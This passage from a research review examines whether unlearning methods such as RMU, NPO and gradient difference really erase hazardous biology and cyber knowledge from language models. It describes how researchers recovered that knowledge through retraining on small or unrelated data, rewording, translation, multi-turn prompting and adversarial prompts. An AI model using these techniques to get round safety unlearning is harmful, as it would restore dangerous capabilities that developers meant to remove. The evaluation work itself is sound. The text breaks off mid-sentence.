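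There is strong evidence that RMU works as a switch. Łucki and colleagues asked the unlearned Zephyr-7B a harmless question about how to protect oneself from bacteria. The answer began with sensible advice about washing hands, then became misspelled and finally nonsensical. Replacing "bacteria" with "viruses" or "pathogens" also led to a garbled answer. They then tracked the model's activations token by token through a biology question. At layer 7, the activations looked normal for the first 22 tokens. The 23rd token was the first part of a technical term, and from there on the activations of almost all tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. If the model had merely lost some facts, one word in the question should not have disrupted almost everything after it.

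The size of the disruption also suggests that the RMU model isn't simply ignorant. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Łucki and colleagues had the original model continue the hazard questions, then measured the RMU model's perplexity on those continuations. It was about 2,370, some 1,600 times the original model's. A model that knew no virology but still knew English should have a much lower perplexity.

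A switch would also explain why Li and colleagues' linear probes failed, which they took as evidence that the knowledge had really been removed. If a switch in the early layers fills the activations with noise, a probe that reads those activations will fail even if the weights still contain the facts.

Before RMU, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied fine-tuning in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used artificial tasks, where it is easier to see what a model has learned, and found that fine-tuning rarely alters the model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, that makes the capabilities appear to have changed. A few steps of training on a task that needs a hidden capability can restore it. These results make it likely that unlearning also adds a wrapper, but they don't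 prove it, because the experiments did not involve removing facts from a chatbot.

### Which parts of the activations change

If unlearning adds a wrapper, it should disturb what the texts on a topic have in common much more than what distinguishes one fact from another. Xiao and colleagues tested a similar prediction. They recorded activations in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, while the thousands of remaining minor components each accounted for little.

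They then compared the activations at three stages: *h*₀ in the original model, *h*₁ after unlearning and *h*₂ after relearning. For each component, with direction *v*, they calculated

change ratio = |(*h*₁ − *h*₀)·*v*| / the sum of the same quantity over all components,

recovery ratio = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)·*v* / (*h*₁ − *h*₀)·*v*.

The dot stands for projection, which measures how far the activations moved along *v*. The change ratio is the component's share of all the movement that unlearning caused. A recovery ratio of 1 means relearning completely reversed the movement along that direction, and 0 means it reversed none.

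Unlearning moved the activations mainly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that movement. The minor components changed little, but those changes were harder to reverse. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking, which is closely related to circuit breaking and also turns activations to a right angle. It also held when Xiao and colleagues used only a quarter of the forget set, and when they trained small adapters instead of all the weights.

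Their explanation is that a direction shared by many texts gets a consistent correction from each of them during relearning. Along a minor component, which reflects the peculiarities of single texts, the corrections largely cancel out. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−*k*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *k* is a positive constant. Suppose that one component has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2 percent along the second. This would explain why so little further training brings so much back. Most of what unlearning did lies along the directions that recover fastest.

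The diagnosis has weak points. The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights, which is only roughly true. Almost any disturbance should also cause large movements along the dominant components. For example, if a method shrank all activations by a tenth, the components with the largest activations would change the most, and the change ratios would look much the same. The recovery ratios are therefore more informative than the change ratios. Xiao and colleagues associate minor components with the details of individual texts, but they did not trace any particular fact to a minor component.

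A better test is to force unlearning to act on the minor components and see whether the effect lasts longer. Xiao and colleagues built a method that does this.

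## Retraining tests that separate hidden from erased knowledge

Three things could explain why an unlearned model answers hazard questions again after more training. The training may have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights. It may have taught the model the answers. Or it may only have made the model better at multiple-choice tests, as seems to have happened when O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false biology papers. An experiment has to rule out the last two explanations before its result is evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

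Early retraining experiments often failed to separate hidden from erased knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite Lynch and colleagues, who retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books after unlearning. Those books answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are, so a correct answer after retraining doesn't show whether the model had kept that knowledge.

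### Why the speed of recovery is a poor guide

Another approach is to measure how fast the knowledge returns. If a model regains a whole subject in a few dozen training steps, it probably still had some of that knowledge. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that speed has no reliable baseline. To judge whether 50 steps is fast, we would need to know how long a model that never had the knowledge would take to learn it.

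Image generators take less compute to train than language models, so *UNO* (2025) could compare generators that had unlearned one kind of picture with generators trained from scratch without it. It then trained each one for 50 steps on 20 examples of the missing kind. On handwritten digits, the unlearned generators regained less than the ones that had never seen the missing digit. On photographs of faces, they regained about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the ones trained from scratch. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the unlearned generators resisted recovery only on the digits.

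*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar puzzle in a very small language model. The researchers taught the model a classification task and then made it unlearn the task, which reduced accuracy from 91.7 percent to about 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Retraining restored the task after 252 steps on average, while a copy that had never learned the task needed only 75. If retraining speed alone measured remaining knowledge, the unlearned model would hold less of the task than a model that had never seen it, which makes no sense. The slow retraining probably reflects the state in which unlearning left the weights rather than how much information they contain.

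A model can also recover quickly in retraining even if it had no hidden knowledge. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single weight *a*, which outputs *a* times its input, and a task in which the right answer is always the input itself. At *a* = 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. One training step can move *a* to 1, which makes every answer right. The model learned a simple rule from the training examples, and that rule also works for every input they left out.

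Founding years follow no such rule, which makes them useful for a test. If the facts in the retraining text don't help a model work out the facts in the exam, the experimenter can retrain it for any length of time without teaching it the answers, so how quickly it improves no longer matters.

### Erasure as zero mutual information

A retraining test needs a definition of erasure that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Suppose the Red Cross had been founded in 1864 instead of 1863, and every text in the training data that mentioned the year gave the later one. Training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning erases the year, nobody given the unlearned weights from one of these two cases can do better than guessing which year was in the training data. The two sets of weights may still differ, because training involves randomness, but the differences must not depend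 on the year.

Deeb and Roger express this idea as mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and *U* the unlearning procedure. Then *U* fully removes the answer if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ)) = 0.

*H*(*Y*) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, which is one bit if the answer is one of two equally likely years. *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who can study the unlearned weights with no limit on time or method.

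This is a strict standard. In another example from Rosati and colleagues, a single weight starts at zero and trains once on a label of either +1 or −1, then only on examples labeled zero. If each step halves the distance to the label, the weight first moves to +0.5 or −0.5, and ten steps later it is within 0.0005 of zero. The model's output is then almost zero, but the sign of the weight still matches the original label, so the mutual information between the weight and that label is still one bit.

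The definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess from everything else the model knows. Deeb and Roger's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A model can use general knowledge to rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not to choose between those two years.

Researchers cannot rerun history with a different founding year, so they estimate the mutual information from accuracy over many facts. If an attacker who has the weights gets most of the answers right, and had no other way of knowing them, the weights must contain the information. Accuracy near chance makes it likely that little information remains, but a better attack might still find some. Deeb and Roger therefore define the ideal unlearning method as the one that minimises the attacker's accuracy under the best possible attack. Any real experiment tries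 only some attacks, so its result is a lower bound on what the weights hold.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The attack they chose is retraining on *T*, and it has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, and split them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on *T* alone.
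4. Question it about *V*.

Retraining on *T* can bring back *V* because unlearning treated both groups alike. If unlearning added a switch that disrupts the model whenever a topic comes up, retraining on *T* can remove the switch, which makes the facts in *V* available again too. If unlearning erased the facts one by one, retraining on *T* restores only *T*. In the notation used earlier for multiple-choice scores, *K* is the share of the answers a model holds, and *s* is the fraction of those it shows. Retraining on *T* should push *s* back towards 1 without increasing *K* for the questions in *V*.

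Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights, and used four data sets.

| Data set | Content | Source of the model's knowledge | Protection against leaks from *T* to *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Dates of separate events |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | Pretraining | *T* and *V* cover different groups of subjects |
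| WMDP-Deduped | Questions from the biology and cyber parts of WMDP | Pretraining | No skill questions or near-duplicates |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning | Years drawn at random |

A typical question from Years asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as answers. In each data set, *T* contains 628 facts and *V* contains 157.

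The researchers tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answer. In the third, the model trains on statements of all the wrong options, such as sentences that date the king's accession to 1971, 1973 and 1978. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on knowledge the model should keep fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value.

Unlearning used ordinary sentences, whereas the retraining and the exam used multiple-choice questions. This guards against a method that only makes the model worse at one format, but it also lets retraining double as quiz practice. To allow for that, Deeb and Roger put the original model through the same retraining and divided one score by the other:

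recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on *V* of the original model after retraining.

For each method they tried six learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each step changes the weights), trained for up to six passes through *T*, and kept the best result. They repeated this with a second choice of *V* and averaged the two results. Because there were so few questions, an accuracy could be off by about 5.5 points either way.

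### What came back, and what did not

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three data sets from pretraining and all three methods. RMU and gradient difference had considerably lowered accuracy on these facts, but retraining the model on other facts reversed most of the loss. The result also held for the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published, and for a model that other researchers had built to resist fine-tuning.

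Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed to erase the facts because they also had to protect the model's other abilities. They applied RMU to the Years data at increasing strength. Even when accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing, retraining still brought back most of the dates, which suggests that RMU had not removed them.

The results were different for the invented birthdays. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answer stayed below 35 percent. This is the best evidence that the test can indicate erased knowledge as well as hidden knowledge. A test that found hidden knowledge in every model couldn't tell the two apart.

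Two controls make both verdicts more credible. In the first, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on those in *T*. Its best accuracy on *V* was 31.2 percent, a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Part of the excess probably comes from keeping the best of many settings, and the model may also have learned to guess better at this kind of question. But it learned almost nothing about the birthdays in *V*, as one would expect when the years are random.

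They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They trained it on the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it answered 98 percent correctly. Then they froze the first half, where training had stored the facts, and applied gradient difference only to the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some people's birth years while still giving those of others. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays to be forgotten and was 82 percent on the others. Retraining on *T* quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays in *V* to 83 percent.

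The stress test was meant to be hard because it hid information about selected individuals. If a single switch hides a whole topic, removing it should be easy, but hiding only certain individuals requires finer targeting. Retraining still recovered the hidden information. Deeb and Roger are cautious about how far this result applies to models that nobody deliberately trained to hide knowledge, and they needed many attempts before the unlearning worked at all.

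Gradient difference seemed to erase birthdays but not the dates of historical events. Deeb and Roger suspect this is because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, as Jain and colleagues found in their artificial tasks, and such changes are easy to reverse. The invented birthdays appeared only in a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining, while a famous date may have appeared in thousands of pretraining documents.

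If this is right, tests that first teach a model fictitious facts and then unlearn them make unlearning look more thorough than it is. TOFU, which uses 200 invented authors, is such a test, and much of the evidence for NPO comes from it. NPO's success on TOFU doesn't show that it would also erase virology that a model learned in pretraining.

The birthday result is fragile, though, because it comes from one data set and an earlier version of the experiment had the opposite result. In that version, retraining did recover the birthdays, but a few names appeared more than once with different years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. It isn't clear why a few duplicates would matter so much, since repeating a name with a different year should teach the model a wrong answer. The results for knowledge from pretraining are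 more reliable because they agree across three data sets and three methods.

### How much knowledge a recovery rate of 88 percent represents

The recovery rate compares raw accuracies, so it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge, which makes a rate of zero practically impossible. Suppose the original model scores 65 percent on *V* after retraining. An unlearned model that has lost every fact still scores 25 percent by guessing, so its recovery rate is 25/65, or 38 percent.

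To correct for this, let *p* be the original model's accuracy after retraining, *R* the recovery rate and *g* the score of a model that has none of the knowledge. The share of the knowledge that came back is

(*Rp* − *g*) / (*p* − *g*).

Suppose a model scores 65 percent before unlearning, and retraining the unlearned model recovers 88 percent of that score, bringing it to 57.2 percent. If guessing alone would score 25 percent, retraining has restored 32.2 of the original 40 points above chance, or about 80 percent.

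The right value for *g* is debatable. The control with unseen birthdays suggests 31 percent when the experimenter picks the best of many runs. The value could be higher for the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the full biology set, and a model trained on several hundred such questions might learn to do this. The table shows what each assumption would imply, using illustrative figures and an original score of 65 percent.

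| Score without any of the knowledge (*g*) | Lowest possible recovery rate | Knowledge recovered when the rate is 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 38% | about 80% |
| 31% (as with unseen birthdays) | 48% | about 77% |
| 46% (choosing the longest option) | 71% | about 59% |

Even under the least favourable assumption, more than half of the knowledge returned. That assumption can't apply to the Years data, because every option is a single year and none is longer than the others. Knowledge of the dates also returned, so quiz practice doesn't explain the main result.

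The correction also changes the interpretation of the birthday results. If the original model scored about 98 percent on the birthdays, as the model in the stress test did before unlearning, a recovery rate of 35 percent corresponds to an accuracy of about 34 percent, only three points above the control that had never seen them. By this measure, gradient difference and random incorrect answer removed nearly all the knowledge the test could detect.

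Retraining did not recover about a fifth of the knowledge from pretraining, if accuracy at the level of guessing counts as no knowledge. Unlearning may have erased some of it. But retraining may also have failed to recover facts that are still there, or unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to answer questions. With an uncertainty of 5.5 points on each accuracy measurement, the test can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it would miss a method that had erased one fact in twenty.

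### Ten harmless examples

Retraining on *T* assumes an attacker who already holds several hundred of the forbidden facts. Other experiments show that an attacker needs far less. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, as well as a version trained to refuse (DPO), on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set (general biology) and Wikipedia. The original model scores 64.4 percent on the biology questions.

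| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before fine-tuning (%) | After 10 retain-set samples (%) | After 5 forget-set samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

Ten general biology samples cannot contain the answers to 1,273 specialist questions, so retraining on them could not have retaught those answers. General ability, measured by MMLU, hardly changed. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three versions returned to their original level.

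The refusal-trained model serves as a reference for knowledge that is only hidden. Retraining on ten harmless samples restored about 80 percent of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 92 percent for RMU. By this measure, RMU suppressed the knowledge less firmly than refusal training did, even though RMU was supposed to remove it.

NPO resisted retraining better, with about 66 percent of the lost accuracy restored, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in its results. They may be right, but accuracy returned fully after retraining on 1,000 samples, which suggests that not much was erased. The NPO model had also lost six points of general ability before retraining, and a damaged model may need more training before it answers well.

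Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, went further. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from two chat models using either RMU or LLMU, a gradient-ascent method, then fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages with no particular connection to biology. The models' biology scores are below.

| Model and method | Original (%) | After unlearning (%) | After training on web text (%) |
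|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |

The figures come from 1,000 training steps, but Doshi and Stickland found that 100 were enough in most cases. Cybersecurity scores also returned to their original level.

The scores after unlearning are below the 25 percent expected from guessing because the models often didn't answer with one of the four letters, which counted as wrong. When Zephyr-7B did choose a letter after LLMU, it was right 69 percent of the time, about as often as the original model. Most of its low score therefore came from missing answers, and training on the web text mainly got it to choose a letter again. The RMU model was right only 39 percent of the time when it chose a letter, so the training must also have made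 its answers more accurate.

Doshi and Stickland also tried to unlearn all of biology, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. RMU lowered the biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 69.6 to 13.6 percent, and retraining on general web text restored it to 69.5 percent. Web pages contain some biology, but hardly enough to reteach the subject almost to its former level in a few hundred steps. The recovery is consistent with the retraining having removed an obstacle to knowledge the model still had.

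### How related the training text has to be

Hu and colleagues tested whether retraining on text related to the missing knowledge, but not containing it, could restore that knowledge. In one experiment, they trained a model on facts about books by the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn them. They retrained it on questions that mentioned some of an author's books, then asked it about another. For example, after retraining on material about the fictitious novel *Promise by the Seine*, the model could again name *Le Petit Sultan*, a title by the same author that did not appear in the retraining text. These attempts succeeded more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often as the unlearning went deeper.

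This result qualifies what the birthday test showed. Both sets of facts came from fine-tuning, but one set largely vanished and the other often returned. The strength of the unlearning and how closely the facts are connected both seem to matter. Two books by one author occur together in the training text, while two strangers' birthdays are unrelated.

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of such connections. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" occurred a chosen number of times. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the beginning of each list, up to and including "Anthony", so the retraining text never showed "Mark" after "Anthony". The table shows how often the model then produced the pair.

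| Length of retraining | Pair occurred once | Pair occurred 3 times | Pair occurred 5 times | Pair occurred 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The retraining text could not have taught the model that "Mark" follows "Anthony", so that link must have survived the unlearning. The link returned more easily when the pair had occurred more often. A pair that had occurred only once never came back, which could mean that unlearning erased it or that 17 steps were too few to reveal it.

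The relevance of the text also made a large difference in this experiment. English text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of women's names did so in 20 percent of attempts and gibberish in 9 percent. Doshi and Stickland, however, got nearly everything back with general web text. The results may differ because a switch that affects a whole topic can disappear under almost any normal training, while a single link between two names needs more specific text to restore it.

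Hu and colleagues also retrained on related text to test for hazardous knowledge. They selected 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same general subjects, and had a language model write background paragraphs from them. They checked that none of these directly answered a test question. They then asked the model under test 70 questions without the four answer options and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining on the background text. Results were similar for gradient difference and NPO.

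Open answers avoid the tricks of multiple-choice tests, but a model that writes fluently about the right subject gets a much better grade than one that produces gibberish, which gets the lowest, even if the fluent model's facts are wrong. Part of the rise from 1.27 to 6.2 may therefore come from the model writing readable English again. The experiments with books and names are more convincing because each answer is one exact string.

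Whether the knowledge appears to have returned can also depend on the question format. Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice answers in models unlearned with RMU, but they could not get the models to complete sentences properly. A recovered multiple-choice score therefore shows that the weights still carry information about the answers, but not that the model can explain or use them.

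### Repetitions on newer models

Later experiments mostly confirm the pattern. Xiao and colleagues repeated the retraining test on Llama-3.1-8B, using four fifths of each data set as *T* and one fifth as *V*. The table gives accuracies on their versions of Years and WMDP-Deduped, with the biology and cyber security questions separated. MLP Breaking is closely related to circuit breaking. The last column, which is not among their results, corrects for guessing by subtracting 25 percent from both the accuracy after retraining and the original model's accuracy, then dividing the first result by the second.

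| Data set and method | Original (%) | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on *T* (%) | Knowledge present after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 91% |
| Cyber security, MLP Breaking | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 64% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 87% |
| Years, RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 91% |
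| Years, MLP Breaking | 68.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 | 61% |

These shares use the original model before any retraining as the baseline, so they are not recovery rates in Deeb and Roger's sense. Quiz practice could have raised the original model's score too, in which case the shares are somewhat too high. Even so, well over half of the knowledge was present in every row. RMU left the least knowledge on biology, and MLP Breaking left the least on the dates. Damage to the model may explain part of RMU's apparent success on biology, because the model had lost nearly 20 points on MMLU. Some newer methods in the same experiments left much less to recover.

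*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a retraining experiment on many unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and directly measures how much unlearning had changed each one on the forget set and on general text. Versions that had changed mainly on the forget set regained a lot. Averaged over biology and cyber security, RMU regained 27 points and the variant Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Versions that had also changed a great deal on general text regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Judged only by scores after retraining, these broken models would have seemed the most thoroughly unlearned.

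Training on unrelated text can also restore unlearned knowledge in smaller models. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes experiments in which Llama 3.2 3B unlearned a set of facts until it answered no questions about them correctly. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to those facts then restored at least some of the knowledge for most of the unlearning methods.

All of these models are small by current standards, with at most about 9 billion weights. The result doesn't depend on one model or one laboratory, but these experiments don't show how well unlearning would work in the far larger systems that companies now deploy.

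### What a failed recovery leaves open

When retraining on *T* recovers most of *V*, we can be fairly confident that the knowledge was hidden, because the answers must have come from the weights. When it recovers nothing, the facts may be gone or the retraining may have been too weak to recover them. Deeb and Roger give the example of a model that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining that model on *T* would recover the facts in *T* but leave those in *V* hidden. The stress test makes this possibility less worrying for the methods in use, though it covered only one kind of selective hiding.

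It is similarly unclear whether gradient difference erased the birthdays or hid each one so well that retraining on the others did not recover it. Anyone claiming erasure would have to try several different attacks, and the number of training runs grows quickly. Even the basic test requires many runs per method, because a poorly chosen learning rate can make hidden knowledge look erased.

Suitable facts are also hard to find. To reduce leaks between questions, Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 biology and cyber questions of WMDP to 785. They discarded any question too similar to another, using a threshold so strict that most of the discarded questions were probably harmless to the test. Some leaks may remain, because facts about one organism or program are often related, and a model that relearns several of them may be able to infer another. Any such leak would make the knowledge look more hidden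 than it was. Leaks can't explain the recovered dates, since knowing the year of a coronation doesn't help a model infer the year an arcade game came out.

Skills can't be split this way. Suppose *T* and *V* are two halves of a set of programming exercises. Training on *T* would improve a model's score on *V* even if the model had never learned to program, so a good score would not show that the skill had been hidden rather than erased. Deeb and Roger therefore removed the WMDP questions about what a piece of code does, and they say that their method cannot evaluate the unlearning of capabilities. Their finding that unlearning hides technical knowledge applies only to facts. Testing whether unlearning removes or only hides the ability to find a flaw in a program needs a different kind of experiment.

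## Recovery without retraining: reworded questions and internal activations

Retraining changes a model's weights, so researchers who use it as a test have to rule out the possibility that the new training taught the model the answers. If a model gives the missing answers while its weights stay the same, the answers must already have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues make this argument about the recovery methods they tried that don't change the weights.

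Some information can still come from outside the model. For example, telling a model that its answer was wrong rules out one of the four options. But a short prompt that doesn't mention biology cannot supply the answers to 1,273 specialist questions. A better score may also reflect test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest option is right on 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions, so a recovered score of about 46 percent is much weaker evidence that the knowledge remained than a score close to the original model's.

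### Rewording and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland asked unlearned models the hazard questions in other forms, such as a poem, a version without technical terms or a translation. They also placed five answered exam questions from another subject, such as law, before the hazard question. These examples show the model what an answer should look like but teach it no biology. The table gives each model's highest biology score in any of these tests.

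| Model and method | Direct question (%) | Best reworded or with examples (%) | Correct among questions answered in that test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 22.0 | 60.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 27.4 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 10.8 | none counted | below 35 |

Doshi and Stickland report increases of up to 1,750 percent, but the largest started from a very low score. In cyber security, the Llama model's score after LLMU rose from 1.0 to 17.8 percent, which is still lower than random guessing would get. Scores can be this low because replies without one of the four letters count as wrong.

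The last column is more informative. After LLMU, the Llama model gave a letter on only about 5 percent of the biology questions. Translating the questions raised that share to about 77 percent, and 48.6 percent of those answers were correct. By the formula that corrects for guessing, the model knew the answer to about 31 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 61 percent for the original model. Much of the knowledge was evidently still available, although some correct answers may have come from test-taking cues.

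RMU held up better. No test raised the Llama model's score above 35 percent correct, and Doshi and Stickland treat anything below that as too close to guessing to be useful. But the same model returned to its original score after fine-tuning on ordinary web pages, so its resistance to rewording did not mean that the knowledge was gone.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods in three model families. Only ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) clearly failed. With irrelevant text in another language before each biology question, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored 57.3 percent, compared with about 30 percent on the plain questions and 66.5 percent for the original model. After the correction for guessing, that is nearly four fifths of the original knowledge. The added text contained no biology,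 and the score is well above what always choosing the longest option would achieve.

The other seven methods held up against every rewording. RMU, circuit breaking and a method called PB&J did so while keeping most of the model's general ability. The remaining four, including gradient difference, also lowered general ability, so some of their resistance may come from damage to the model as a whole.

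Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly, and that many earlier reports of recovery were really changes in answer format. The 1,750 percent figure supports their claim about format. Their conclusion about RMU goes too far, because the reworded questions were still about hazardous biology and would set off a switch triggered by that topic.

### Asking the model again

People often ask a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer. Pan and Wang (2026) tested how this affects unlearned models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. After each model answered a WMDP biology question, they asked it to reconsider, without indicating whether the answer was right. The table shows some of the results.

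| Model | First answer correct (%) | Correct after reconsidering (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| after gradient difference | 25.7 | 48.0 | 25.5 |
| after NPO with a retain loss | 25.4 | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| after RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 9.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 35.4 |
| after gradient difference | 25.5 | 32.7 | 17.6 |
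| after NPO with a retain loss | 25.5 | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| after RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 37.8 |

The request to reconsider helped the Llama models that had gone through gradient difference or NPO but not the original models, so it isn't a general way to get better answers. The changed answers make it unlikely that only the Llama models' test-taking had recovered, even though their new scores are near the 46 percent of the longest-option rule. After NPO, the Llama model changed 32.6 percent of its answers and gained 27.4 points, so at least 84 percent of the changes went from a wrong answer to the right one. A random switch from a wrong answer would be right a third of the time, and a switch to the longest option probably not much more than half. The model must have had substantial information about which answers were correct.

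The effect was much weaker in Zephyr-7B. Asking again lowered the original Zephyr-7B's score by more than seven points, so the gains of its unlearned versions may understate how much knowledge remained in them.

Pan and Wang also told the models when an answer was wrong and removed that option before the second attempt. This test is less clean because guessing alone would get half of all questions right over the two attempts. A more useful measure is accuracy on the questions a model missed the first time, where guessing among the three remaining options succeeds 33 percent of the time. The Llama model got 61 percent of these right after NPO with a retain loss and 37 percent after RMU.

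RMU therefore again stayed close to chance. But when Pan and Wang told the Llama RMU model that it was wrong and left all four options open, it changed its answer only 18 percent of the time, while the original model almost always did. They interpret this as rigid behaviour rather than deeper erasure. Likewise, with stronger versions of gradient ascent and NPO, less knowledge came back in the second round, but the models also stopped responding to corrections.

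Even unrelated conversation can restore some knowledge. Pan and Wang asked models a series of questions, gave them feedback, and then asked one hazard question. In many of the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent or NPO, accuracy on the hazard question rose even when the earlier questions were about sociology and had no answer options. The feedback included correct answers to the earlier questions, but those sociology answers could not have taught the models the biology needed for the hazard question.

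### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

Deliberate attacks usually recover more knowledge than ordinary rewording does, and Diamant and colleagues found that they recover the most when the attacker has full access to the model. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (December 2026) reported that researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests.

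*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on TOFU, the set of 200 invented authors, rather than on hazardous knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model of about 3 billion weights on the authors' biographies, then made it unlearn some of them with NPO, RMU and two other methods. They attacked versions that had unlearned only two authors, whom TOFU covers with 40 questions. By a standard measure, these versions behaved almost like a model that had never been trained on the two.

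The 84.3 percent is a share of responses, not of facts. The 320 responses per method came from eight kinds of adversarial prompt for each of the 40 questions. Another language model scored each response on how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. After unlearning with the four methods, 72.8 to 84.3 percent of responses leaked, compared with 87.5 percent before unlearning.

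So the attacks worked nearly as well on the unlearned models as on an unprotected one. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. With a threshold of only 0.2, a response could count as a leak because a few details happened to be right, so a model that had never read about the two authors might also leak fairly often by this measure. In a manual check of ten responses, the automatic judge's verdicts matched people's on seven.

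Gupta and colleagues also asked their questions plainly in seven other languages and found leaks in only 2.95 percent of cases. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports less reassuring results for three other models, in which forgetting often carried over between closely related languages but could weaken a great deal between distant ones or across scripts. The low figure from Gupta and colleagues may partly reflect how their model learned the facts. If it was trained on the biographies only in English, it may have answered poorly in Japanese or Arabic even before unlearning.

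### Reading an answer from the activations

A researcher with access to the weights can look for the answer in the model's activations instead of relying on its reply. The simplest tool is the linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a network that has only three activations. A researcher records them while the network processes text about cats, and they average 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction, and new text whose activations point the same way is probably about cats too.

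For multiple-choice questions, a probe can have one direction for each letter. It computes

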